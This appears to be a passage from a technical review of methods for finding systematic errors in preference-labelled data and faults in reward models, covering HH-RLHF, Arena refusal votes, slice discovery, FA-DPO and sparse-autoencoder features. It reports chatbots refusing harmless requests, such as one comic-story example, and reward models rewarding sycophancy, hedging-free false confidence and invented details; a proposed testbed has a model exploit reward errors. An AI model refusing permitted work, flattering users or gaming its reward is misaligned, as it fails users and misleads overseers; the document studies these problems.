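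| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 | Not significant | +0.014 |

The imprints suggest that the model mostly learned what it was meant to learn from the dataset. Before training on HH-RLHF, it gave harmless responses lower scores than harmful ones, and afterwards it gave them much higher scores. It also began to penalise coherence slightly, which was almost certainly unintended.

Alignment resistance is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the rejected response the higher score. It was 43% for the first model and 26% for the second. The 26% is a share of all 160,800 pairs, or about 42,000, although the abstract makes it sound like a rate within the parts of the dataset where an LLM judge also disagreed with the human labels. Both models contradicted the label on 18% of the pairs, and only the second did on another 8%. Unlike the first model, the second had trained on all of these HH-RLHF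 labels, so the 26% isn't a held-out rate.

To check whether the labels or the reward models were right, Revel and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo's annotations to choose the more helpful response in each pair, or the more harmless one if both were equally helpful. These choices matched 86% of the labels that both reward models agreed with, 47% of those that only the second model contradicted, and 34% of those that both contradicted.

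That is limited support for the reward model, because the judge had no preference on 73% of the pairs and the percentages can only refer to the remaining 27%. If the share of pairs with no preference was the same in every group, the judge agreed with the second model rather than the label on about one disagreement in six, or 4% of the dataset. Revel and colleagues also suspect that the two models assess helpfulness and harmlessness similarly because their earlier training was similar, which would make their agreement less informative.

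Revel and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the dataset. When they read some of the pairs, they often couldn't tell the two responses apart, and the reward model's scores for them were often nearly equal. With scores that close, a small error is enough to put the rejected response ahead. The researchers say they can't determine whether the labels on such pairs are noisy or the model is too inaccurate to distinguish the responses.

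They also found more disagreement when the rejected response had good properties or the chosen one had bad ones, as the last two columns of the table show. Some such pattern is inevitable because the features in these columns depend on the label. A model that rewards eloquence will contradict more of the labels that reject an eloquent response, whether the labeller or the model is right. For every feature with a significant effect except coherence, the sign is what one would expect from its imprint. So although labelling mistakes could also produce this pattern, these columns contain little evidence about them beyond what the imprints already show.

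The size of the effects is also unclear. Revel and colleagues describe a logistic regression, in which a coefficient of 0.117 would mean that an eloquent rejected response raises the odds of disagreement by 12%. But the published standard errors are too small for a logistic regression on this many pairs. They are consistent with a linear regression, in which the same coefficient would mean that the probability of disagreement rises by nearly 12 percentage points.

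Eloquence may not be a dependable feature. When two smaller language models annotated 1% of the data, they largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo about harmlessness, but their judgements of eloquence and tone were nearly unrelated to GPT-4 Turbo's. A developer who uses an LLM judge to describe pairs should repeat the annotation with another judge before trusting any region defined by those descriptions.

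Revel and colleagues tested the effect of tone more directly by having a language model reword 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning. On those pairs, the reward model's agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%. The odds that the model stopped agreeing with a label were 13% higher when rewording made the chosen response less positive. Since the content stayed much the same, this is better evidence of a fault in the model than any correlation in the table.

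### Slice discovery blames the model

Researchers who study image and text classifiers call this kind of search slice discovery. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as finding groups of examples on which a model's average loss exceeds its overall average by some margin, and which are similar enough for a person to see what they share. Like the search for bad labels, the method uses held-out predictions.

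A slice with high loss is a region with high disagreement between the model and the labels. Slice discovery uses the same mathematics as a search for bad labels, but it assumes the labels are right and reports the disagreement as a failure of the model.

Yu and colleagues' method doesn't need a list of features. It links each example to its nearest neighbours in embedding space, then gives each example i a weight w_i between 0 and 1 so as to maximise

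Σ w_i × loss_i + λ × Σ w_i × w_j × q_ij

where q_ij is 1 if examples i and j are linked and 0 if they aren't. The first sum favours examples with high loss, the second favours examples that are neighbours, and λ sets the balance. A cap on the total weight stops the slice from growing to cover the whole dataset, and the examples with the highest weights form the slice.

They tested it on dcbench, a benchmark with 886 image-classification settings in which the bad slices are known. Some of the slices consist of images with noisy labels, so the benchmark also tests whether a method can find mislabelled regions, although it isn't described that way. On these slices, 61% of the method's ten highest-ranked examples belonged to the known slice, compared with 52% for an older method, Domino, and 43% and 29% for two others. The new method's average precision, which measures the whole ranking, was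 only 38%. Its top-ranked examples were therefore a fair guide to where the mislabelled region was, but a poor one to how far it extended.

In one case study, Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on about 244,000 online comments, each labelled toxic or not. It recognised 61% of the comments labelled toxic, but only 25% of those in the slice that the method found. The researchers read a sample of this slice and report that its comments mostly express a positive attitude towards minority groups. They conclude that the classifier wrongly treats such comments as harmless, which assumes that the labels are correct. But a comment that defends a minority may well be harmless, in which case the classifier is right and the labels are wrong. The loss can't be used to tell which explanation is correct. In a collection of celebrity photographs, Domino's slice for people labelled as not blond did include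 blond women, which Yu and colleagues attribute to label noise.

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) try to explain slices as well as find them. Their classifier predicts a set of named concepts, such as a bird's size or a lake in the background, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. To see which concepts cause mistakes, they switch each one on or off and measure how much the prediction changes. They then group the misclassified examples by the concepts most responsible for the mistakes.

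On four image datasets with known bad slices, between 78% and 100% of the ten top-ranked examples belonged to the right slice, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino under the same conditions. In one setting on a dataset of bird photographs, 72% of Domino's top ten belonged to the right slice, but only 17% of all the examples in the slices did. A reviewer who read only the top ten would badly overestimate how many examples share the problem.

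Konforti and colleagues also warn that automatic descriptions of slices can be unreliable. For a group of misclassified women's faces, one existing tool produced the description "native", and Domino produced "man". A developer can check a description by treating it as a new feature and measuring the disagreement rate on fresh pairs that fit it.

Their method forms slices only from the examples that the model gets wrong. This works well when the labels are right, but a search for bad labels would miss the wrong labels that the model has learned to repeat. The method also ranks very small slices lower, using a crude but convenient alternative to a significance test. It multiplies each slice's score by 1 − e^(−N/τ), where N is the number of examples in the slice and τ is a constant that the user sets.

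Some regions are hard to describe but easy to recognise. To find these regions, or "slices", Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, ask a person whether selected examples belong to a slice and train a classifier on the answers. They select the examples the classifier is least sure about. In a dataset of online comments, a few hundred answers were enough to recognise comments about women or Christians with high accuracy. Slices based on readers' reactions were harder to recognise. For the reaction "disagree", the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy after a person had labelled 250 of the 12,504 available examples. That may be less impressive than it sounds, because if only a fifth of the comments belong to the slice, a classifier that always answers no is right 80% of the time.

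Researchers have made the same assumption when studying reward models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) takes 50 preference pairs for each reward model and has a language model suggest why the reward model scored one response higher. It keeps an explanation as a possible bias if the reward model contradicts a clear human preference and changing the suspected property moves the scores as predicted. The second condition establishes that the reward model responds to the property, but whether it should depends on the human label, which the method assumes is correct. If labellers had preferred confident falsehoods, the method could report a preference for accuracy as a bias.

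### Estimating the chance of a flip

*When Human Preferences Flip* makes the opposite assumption, that the model's preferences are roughly right and the labels may not be. Its method, FA-DPO, trains a chatbot on preference labels while learning which features make a label likely to be wrong. If p is the probability that the recorded choice is the true preference, and ε (epsilon) is the probability that a label on this pair gets flipped, the probability of the recorded label is

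(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

A logistic regression estimates ε from the two responses' average length and difference in length, how predictable each text is to the language model, and the model's implied scores. These features all stay the same if the two responses are swapped, so they avoid the problem with label-dependent features in *SEAL*. After a warm-up, training alternates between the regression and the chatbot.

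The estimate of ε determines how strongly each label affects the chatbot. At ε = 0 the label has its usual influence, at 0.5 it has none, and above 0.5 it pushes the chatbot towards the response that the labeller rejected. The method therefore corrects a region according to its features, without identifying which of its labels are wrong.

To test this, the researchers planted errors in two datasets, UltraFeedback and a version of HH-RLHF called HH Golden, in which the chosen and rejected responses are easy to tell apart. They used a randomly chosen formula to give each pair a flip probability based on its features, then flipped every pair with a probability of at least 0.8. This made every label wrong in the region defined by those features. They adjusted the formula to flip between 10% and 40% of the pairs. FA-DPO's estimates of the flip probabilities had a correlation of 0.935 with the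 planted ones.

The results for ordinary training (DPO) suggest how a mislabelled region affects a model when nothing in training flags the region. The table shows a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on unaltered HH Golden test pairs. The middle columns are calculated from the model's accuracy when trained without flipped labels (98.9%), assuming the region is as common in the test pairs as in the training pairs.

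| Labels flipped | Expected if the rule carries over | Expected if the model learns the exception | Ordinary training | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.9% | 89.1% | 93.5% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 98.9% | 79.3% | 83.5% | 98.1% |
| 30% | 98.9% | 69.6% | 73.3% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 98.9% | 59.8% | 58.6% | 98.8% |

With ordinary training, the model came much closer to learning the exception than to extending the rule to it. A search based on where such a model disagrees with the labels could miss the region entirely.

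FA-DPO probably avoids this because of its timing. A network tends to learn general patterns before exceptions, and the warm-up lets the regression learn where labels contradict the general pattern while the model still follows it. With 20% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 97–99% with the warm-up and 77–85% without it. A developer could apply the same idea by searching for disagreement with both an early checkpoint and the finished model.

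In the formula, replacing ε with 1 − ε and p with 1 − p leaves the probability of the recorded label unchanged, so no amount of data can distinguish the two cases. If 34% of the labels on some kind of pair favour the correct answer, the true preference for it could be 90% with 70% of the labels flipped, or 10% with 30% flipped. The paper proves that the regression finds the right flip probabilities if the model's preferences are already accurate, and that the model learns the right preferences if the flip probabilities are accurate. In a region like C, a developer can't assume that either condition holds.

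The test also favoured FA-DPO, because the planted errors came from the same kind of formula that it fits. Its estimates followed average length almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.951, but the researchers had limited it to features based on length, so it didn't have to discover which feature mattered. On UltraFeedback without planted errors, it raised accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but judges preferred its chatbot's answers no more often than those from ordinary training. Nobody knows the true flip probabilities in UltraFeedback, and a high estimate could equally mark pairs on which people honestly disagree.

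### Planting an error and searching for it

The direct way to validate a feature search is to create a mislabelled region and see whether the search finds it. Anthropic proposes a testbed for a related problem, in which a model exploits errors in its reward signal. Researchers would start with a correct signal R* and add systematic errors to get R. They would make sure the model understands the errors, for example by explaining them in its instructions. They would then train the model on R and measure its performance on R*.

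To test a feature search, a researcher would start with preference pairs whose answers can be verified, so that the correct labels are known. The researcher would choose a feature, such as "the incorrect answer is more confident", and flip a fixed share of the labels on the pairs that have it. These pairs form the planted region. A colleague who doesn't know the feature would then train the comparison model and run the search. The score would depend on whether the chosen feature ranks near the top, what share of the reported region is in the planted region, and what share of the planted region is in the reported one.

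A limited search of the literature found no study that has done this with preference data. Several come close.

| Study | Errors planted | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Wu | Swapped labels, at random or on pairs with narrow or wide leads | The reward model's accuracy and score margins |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | Random or slightly shifted preference strengths | The reward model's accuracy |
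| *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* | Flips on 10–30% of labels | How precisely the method flags single labels, and the quality of the chatbot |
| *When Human Preferences Flip* | Flips determined by features | Estimated flip probabilities, with the features given in advance |
| Yu and colleagues | Noisy labels in known slices of an image dataset | Whether the search finds the slice |

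*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reports flagging labels more precisely than other recent methods, but its method gives full weight to every label that matches the model's prediction. If the model had fitted region C separately, the wrong labels there would also keep full weight.

A useful test would plant errors at several rates above and below 50%, since a search that works at 30% may fail at 70%. It would also vary the size of the region and leave the planted feature off the list in some runs, because a developer's list won't always include the right feature. The test would need to cover more than one topic. In the experiment by Afsharrad and colleagues, preferences about safety held up well even under heavy noise, so an error planted there might be unusually easy to find.

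Two control runs would show how often the search raises a false alarm. In the first, the researcher would flip the same number of labels at random, and the search should report no region. In the second, the researcher would plant a region of pairs on which careful people disagree, with every label recorded correctly. A search based on disagreement will probably report that region too, and the run would show how often reviewers mistake a difference of taste for an error.

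## Reading systematic errors off the labels themselves

Searching for labels that the trained model disagrees with works poorly in regions where the model has learned the labellers' mistake. An alternative is to ignore the model's predictions and look for features that predict which response the labellers chose. A person then decides whether the labellers should have preferred those features. This method suits systematic errors because the more consistently labellers make a mistake, the better the feature behind it predicts their choices.

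The most developed version is *What's In My Human Feedback* (ICLR 2026), by researchers at Berkeley and Meta. It derives its features from the data, whereas *SEAL* started from 19 that its researchers had listed in advance.

### From response pairs to named features

An embedding model first converts each response into a list of 1,536 numbers. Subtracting one list from the other gives the difference between the two responses:

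d = e(A) − e(B)

No single number in d means much to a person, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This is a small network that has to rebuild its input from a few active features. Leaving out constants, it computes

z = W·d, keeping only the strongest values and setting the rest to 0

d ≈ V·z

and training adjusts W and V to make V·z as close to d as possible. Here z has 32 features, of which about four are active for an average pair. With so few active at once, each feature has to capture a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as one response using emojis. A positive value means that response A has more of the property, and a negative value that B does.

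Researchers more often use sparse autoencoders with tens of thousands of features to study the inner workings of language models. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and warn that differences in design and evaluation make it harder to judge how well the autoencoders work. For preference pairs, a short list of features seems to be enough to predict the labels. Going from 32 to 128 features didn't improve prediction, but on Community Alignment it raised the number of distinct features from 24 to 72, so a developer looking for small mislabelled regions might want the longer list.

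The researchers next name the features. GPT-5 reads five pairs on which a feature is strongly active and describes how the two responses differ. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then reads 300 other pairs and records whether the description fits response A better (+1), response B better (−1) or neither (0). The researchers correlate these scores with the feature's values. They try five descriptions for each feature, keep the best, and drop the feature if the correlation isn't significant after a Bonferroni correction.

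On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed this check. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data in fewer dimensions, only 4.9 passed. But with 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of only about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the average was just 0.33. A name is therefore a rough guide to what a feature responds to, and the researchers advise reading pairs with a range of values for that feature before relying on its name.

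Only the last step uses the labels. For each named feature, a logistic regression estimates

P(labeller chooses A) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count)

so that β measures how strongly the feature goes with being chosen when the two responses are equally long. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which compares a response that has the feature with one whose rival has it. An effect of −31 points means that the response with the feature wins about 35% of the time and its rival about 65%.

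### Measurable and expressed preferences

*What's In My Human Feedback* distinguishes a dataset's measurable preferences from its expressed preferences. Measurable preferences are the features on which the two responses in a pair differ. If the responses in every pair are either both secular or both religious, labellers' choices can't reveal a preference for either. Expressed preferences are the features that predict which response labellers chose.

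Which preferences a developer can measure depends on how the responses were produced. Contributors to PRISM and Community Alignment were given the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 different models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment's came from one model that the researchers had prompted to express diverse values, and they differ more in content. A labeller with a bias against refusals would therefore have had far more chances to show it in PRISM. Examining how the responses differ requires no labels, so a developer can do it before paying for any.

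Errors would appear among the expressed preferences, but the regression doesn't show whether a given preference is an error or reasonable, so a person has to make the judgement in the last column of the following table.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Is the preference a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points | Depends on the request and the policy |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points | Usually a matter of taste |
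| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | Yes, where the honest answer is uncertain |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 points | No, under most policies |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points | Probably not, for these prompts |

The researchers concluded that labellers probably rejected responses promoting sustainability because the topic had little to do with the request. The pairs support this explanation over political bias. In one, a user asked for outfit ideas for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or thrift shopping for the sake of the environment. Flipping these labels would be wrong, but a reward model might learn from them to penalise any mention of sustainability, even when a user asks about it. Collecting more pairs in which the topic is relevant would address this.

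The table also shows that datasets can contradict each other. HH-RLHF's labellers tended to reject responses that complied with violent or illegal requests, while Arena's voters tended to reject refusals. A developer who combines the two datasets would train one reward model on conflicting preferences.

### How much of the choice the features explain

To see how much the features miss, the researchers compared them with a 3-billion-parameter reward model that read the full text. They measured both by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pair won by A gets a higher predicted probability for A than a randomly chosen pair won by B. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows the features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

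| Dataset | AUC, about four active features | AUC, reward model | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit comments | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

On Arena, a few features can predict almost everything the reward model can predict about the votes. On HH-RLHF, they miss most of what the reward model can predict, so a systematic error there could easily be one that these features don't capture.

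The features were also somewhat related to the reasons people gave. In Community Alignment, 60.4% of labellers' written explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The judge counted a match even if the labeller liked something the feature described as missing, so this result shows that the features are relevant, but not that their direction is right.

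### Refusals on Arena

The strongest expressed preference on Arena was against refusals. The researchers read the pairs on which this feature was most active. Usually one response refused a toxic request, correctly in their view, while the other often contained unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response. Whether such a vote is an error depends on the standard used to judge it, since many of these users presumably got what they wanted.

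The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of these pairs and retrained a reward model. The two Arena releases they used contain about 240,000 votes before filtering, so the change affected only a small part of the data. They tested the retrained model on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), built as a harder successor to RewardBench. Each of its 450 safety items has four responses, and a reward model is right if it gives the correct one the highest score, so guessing would score 25%.

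The reward model scored 8.9% when trained on the original votes and 46.2% when trained with 1,000 labels flipped. Its accuracy on the rest of the benchmark stayed within the margin of error. This is good evidence that the model had learned from the votes to give refusals lower scores. The same flips changed Arena's ranking of chatbots, moving 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on the site's Elo scale. A 50-point lead on that scale corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons.

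The 8.9% also suggests that checking for disagreement with this reward model would probably not have exposed the problem. This is an inference, because the researchers don't report how often the model disagreed with the votes on refusals. A model that scores well below chance has learned the voters' pattern, so on pairs with one refusal it would usually predict that the other response wins. If it always did, it would disagree with about 35% of the labels on those pairs. That rate would look ordinary, because an AUC of 0.716 typically goes with disagreement on roughly a third of all labels. On the pairs with the most extreme values, where voters almost always chose the unsafe response, the labels would look exceptionally clean. The few labels flagged there would be votes for the refusal, which are consistent with a safety policy.

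A standard from outside the dataset exposed the problem, first through the researchers' reading of the pairs and then through the benchmark. Reward models trained on other data might also have exposed it. The leading models that Malik and colleagues tested scored between 88% and 97% on the safety items, so a committee of them would probably have contradicted many of these votes. The repaired model scored 46.2%, still far below the leading models.

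### Harmful and harmless refusals

The 37-point rise in the safety score doesn't show that the model got better at judging which requests are harmful. In every safety item, the correct response refuses and the other three comply, so a model that gave refusals the highest score whatever the request would score 100%. The other parts of the benchmark cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, staying on topic and questions with several right answers, and none is designed to catch a model that has come to favour needless refusals. To detect that, a developer would need a second test of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

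The concern is real because the method embeds only the responses. "I can't help with that" has the same embedding whether the user asked for a bomb recipe or a bread recipe. The other response in the pair often reveals what the user wanted, which may be why adding the prompt raised the average AUC only from 0.717 to 0.726, even in the best version the researchers tried. The gain was larger on HH-RLHF, from 0.647 to 0.674. A prompt can also matter a great deal for deciding whether a label is wrong, even if it adds little to predictions of what labellers chose.

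The feature's name is imprecise in other ways. It was active on 16% of Arena pairs, but a language model that checked for explicit refusals found them in only 8.8%. A separate feature, "produces explicit or erotic content instead of refusing", changed the win rate by just 1 point, which is odd if voters generally prefer unsafe content to refusals. One of the four examples the researchers published is a request for a comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. One chatbot refused because of "implied harmful acts", but many careful people would agree with the voters who preferred the story.

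Other studies suggest that people dislike refusals even when nothing harmful is at stake. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals, although an explanation made the refusals more acceptable. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports a user study in which the way a chatbot responded largely shaped people's experience, while their motivation for asking made almost no difference. If Arena's voters are similar, flipping every vote against a refusal would correct some labels and make others wrong. Flipping only the thousand most extreme votes reduces that risk, provided someone has read a sample of them.

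The regression is also only correlational, and the researchers say they can't be sure any feature caused the choices it predicts. That hardly matters for predicting what a reward model will learn, since the model can pick up any feature that correlates with the labels. It matters more for explaining why voters chose as they did. For example, refusals may lose partly because they are bland or preachy, and controlling for length doesn't account for that.

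Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, came closer to a causal estimate by using the randomness in chatbots' output. Given nearly identical prompts, the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies, so the two groups of users should otherwise be similar. Kireyev examined 13 combinations of model and dataset, using only prompts with at least a slight moderation risk. A refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of them and had no clear effect in the other six. Kireyev measured whether users left the conversation, not whether they voted against a response, but a developer could use the same design for votes by pairing a refusal with a compliant answer from the same model to the same prompt.

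### Questions with a right answer

The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, before they ran the method, because correctness may dominate the labels on such questions and embeddings are unlikely to show whether a response is correct. The method was therefore never tested on the most clear-cut labelling errors, and it may well struggle with them.

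In the running example of 10,000 pairs, 2,000 have one response that is more confident than the other. In 400 of these (region C), the confident response is wrong, and labellers choose it 280 times. Suppose it is right in the other 1,600, and labellers choose it 1,440 times. The confident response then wins 86% of the time. If every label were correct, it would still win 80%. The regression would show a strong preference for confidence in both cases, and a reader couldn't tell whether labellers had been fooled or had chosen correct answers that happened to sound confident.

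To separate the effect of confidence from that of correctness, a developer would have to check the answers and add correctness to the regression as a separate feature. If confident responses won 70% of the pairs in which they were wrong, the labels' bias toward confidence would be clear.

### Principles written by a language model

An older method has a language model propose the explanations directly, without using embedding differences. Constitutional AI is a training technique in which a language model gives feedback according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this by starting from the labels and searching for the list of at most n principles that best enables a language model to reproduce them.

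Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads each pair with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An algorithm clusters similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle at random from each cluster.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the data, recording which response it favours or that it isn't relevant.
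5. The researchers drop principles that don't help to reproduce the labels, or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and keep the n with the most correct choices minus incorrect ones.

To find labelling errors, a language model must be able to recover principles it disagrees with. Findeis and colleagues tested whether models can do this by flipping every label in a sample from AlpacaEval, a set of human comparisons. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the flipped labels without a constitution and 66% with one derived from other flipped pairs, so it could describe and follow preferences it would normally reject. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions.

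They also used the method to look for biases by generating 400 principles from 1,000 pairs and testing the suspicious ones on about 13,000. The principle "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of the labels on Arena and 58% on PRISM. Preferring a numbered list matched 62% and 72% respectively of the labels where it applied. These figures don't control for length, so the preference for lists may partly be a preference for longer answers.

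The principles have the same limits as the autoencoder's features. They may not be the reasons labellers had, and several different lists may explain the same data equally well. The reconstruction test is also not very informative when the language model's choices already match the labels, because a constitution can then hardly improve the match. This will often happen when a similar model supplied the labels.

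*What's In My Human Feedback* compares the two methods on five datasets, using the top ten features from each method per dataset. Of the autoencoder's 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels when tested alongside the method's other features, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. When both methods' features were put in one regression, 34 of the autoencoder's and 21 of Inverse Constitutional AI's were significant. The researchers were testing their own method, but they also report that Inverse Constitutional AI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, and they regard the two as complementary.

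None of the ten principles for Arena mentioned the preference for unsafe responses. The 10% rule may be enough to explain this, since explicit refusals occurred in only 8.8% of pairs. A developer looking for mislabelled regions should lower that threshold, because the same rule would discard anything specific to region C, which makes up 4% of the example.

### Letting labellers correct the description

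Both methods describe a dataset after it has been labelled. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) show people a description of their preferences while they are still choosing. A language model first lists reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, without seeing anyone's choices, and condenses those reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions. The researchers find the direction in embedding space for each dimension. They then fit a person's preferences using only those directions, so they can translate each choice into statements such as "you like emotional depth", which the person can confirm, remove or adjust.

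They tested this on 450 people choosing between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 choosing between films, with 20 choices each. Using the named dimensions instead of the same number of random directions improved predictions of unseen choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Letting people confirm or remove the statements added another 4.5 points for dilemmas but nothing for films.

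For preference labels, this method could bring in the labeller's considered view. Someone who picks a confident false answer, and then reads that they seem to value confidence over accuracy, might say that this isn't what they meant. But a labeller's approval of a summary is an unreliable check on it. In the film experiment, people clearly preferred the summaries that included their confirmations and removals, even though those summaries predicted their choices no better. The method also has not been tried with people judging chatbot responses. In a collection of such responses, 15 named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation, whereas ten dimensions captured about 15% for dilemmas and films.

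## Deciding whether the label or the model is wrong

Suppose a reward model's scores contradict 40% of the labels on pairs in which one response uses more jargon. The labellers may have undervalued accurate technical language, or the model may score jargon too highly. Reward models have enough faults that a developer should find out which explanation is right before changing any labels.

### Faults of the reward model

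In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such faults with counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of a response that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. They tested length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to add more of a feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite with the original, helps cancel out side effects of rewriting.

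Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Four public reward models, trained on the same data, contradicted the majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The rate was above 50% for vagueness and jargon but about 15% for list structure, because people liked lists about as much as the models did. As the researchers acknowledge, three votes are a noisy standard, so the people may have been wrong in some of these conflicts. Vagueness is the clearest fault, because the questions were about scientific research, where a vague answer is hard to defend.

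Bharadwaj and colleagues also searched 2,500 of the models' training pairs for the source of the faults. When only one response had a list, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was only 54.4%, yet the models learned a strong preference for it. Length, flattery and vagueness correlated with the training labels about as they did with people's choices on the test pairs, so the labels don't easily explain why the models' preferences differed from people's on those three features.

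Retraining the model is the better remedy when a fault like this causes the disagreement. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected response had the unwanted feature. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had already chosen flattering responses less often than people did, so training them against flattery widened the gap.

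*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar overcorrection using questions with right answers, which avoids the problem of noisy human votes. The researchers gave five reward models wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, correct solutions of similar length (around 170 words), and correct solutions padded to about 480 words. An older model favoured padding. Several newer ones had been trained on data curated to remove a preference for length. They penalised length so much that they sometimes ranked a short wrong solution above a padded correct one, so cleaning preference data to remove one bias can evidently create the opposite bias.

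The models also penalised hedging. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%, and all five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was stated with doubt. In region C of the running example, the correct answer is hesitant and the incorrect one confident, so a model with this fault will tend to agree with labellers who chose the incorrect answer and contradict those who didn't.

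On questions they otherwise got right, the models sided with a user who suggested a wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues could reduce the length and hedging faults by removing a single direction from the model's internal representation of a response, but this didn't work for agreement with users. Their tests establish that the models are wrong but don't rule out faults in the labels, because labellers who dislike hedging may have trained the models to score it lower.

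### Searching for unknown faults

Both studies tested features that the researchers had chosen in advance. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, instead had a language model suggest features after reading responses and their scores. Other models then rewrote responses to add or remove each feature. A feature counted as a bias if it met two conditions:

average of [r(with the feature) − r(without it)] > 0

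an LLM judge prefers the version with the feature less than half the time

The search kept the suggestions that came closest to meeting both conditions, asked a language model for variations on them, and repeated the process. The researchers tested the remaining suggestions on new prompts, using three models for the rewriting. They applied the method to an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which led the RewardBench 2 rankings at the time. The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate biases, of which 10 were statistically significant on both conditions.

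One line of suggestions began with spelling and typing errors, which the reward model penalised. Three rounds later it had become "Triple spaces between words", which the reward model rewarded and the judge almost never preferred. Labellers probably didn't teach this directly, since few of them can have seen such a response. A developer who found this preference would have good reason to blame the model rather than the labels.

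The researchers also tested a feature they wrote themselves after seeing the search results. On questions about invented events, adding specific false details raised the reward model's score by 2.5 points on average, but the judge preferred the version with those details only 16% of the time. The finding doesn't depend much on the judge, because details about an event that never happened are necessarily false.

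Other candidates depend more heavily on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as the judge in place of people, and the researchers then removed features they didn't consider undesirable. One of the 17 that remained was suggesting a mental health professional to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory, which many careful people would approve of. When a reward model and an LLM judge rate advice like this differently, a developer still has to decide which is right.

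The search could also miss faults that involve rare features. When Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy planted simple preferences in a reward model, the first step was most likely to suggest the right feature if a good share of the sampled responses had it and a good share didn't. The later rounds of variation may help find faults that the first step misses.

*RewardExplainer* tests each explanation in two ways. Adding the suspected property to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one should lower that score. The trained system's explanations passed both tests in 38–48% of cases, compared with 35–38% for explanations from GPT-4o. Any score change in the right direction counted, so random changes would pass both tests about a quarter of the time. A plausible explanation of a reward model's preference is therefore quite likely to be wrong.

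The method found six possible faults in one reward model, including padding, polished wording, assertive wording and invented confidence figures. Training on pairs designed to correct them raised the model's score on a test of such faults from 70.2% to 78.7%. But training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on identifying the right faults.

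### Changing only the feature

Counterfactual pairs can also help explain a flagged region. If the region contains pairs in which one response sounds more confident, the developer can rewrite some responses to change only how confident they sound. The reward model then scores the new pairs, and ordinary labellers and careful reviewers label them.

| Whose choices follow the feature | Most likely explanation |
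|---|---|
| Only the reward model's | The model is at fault |
| Only the labellers' | The labels are systematically wrong |
| The model's and the labellers' | The model has learned the labellers' error |
| All three | The feature improves the response, or nearly everyone likes it |
| Nobody's | Something else about the original pairs causes the disagreement |

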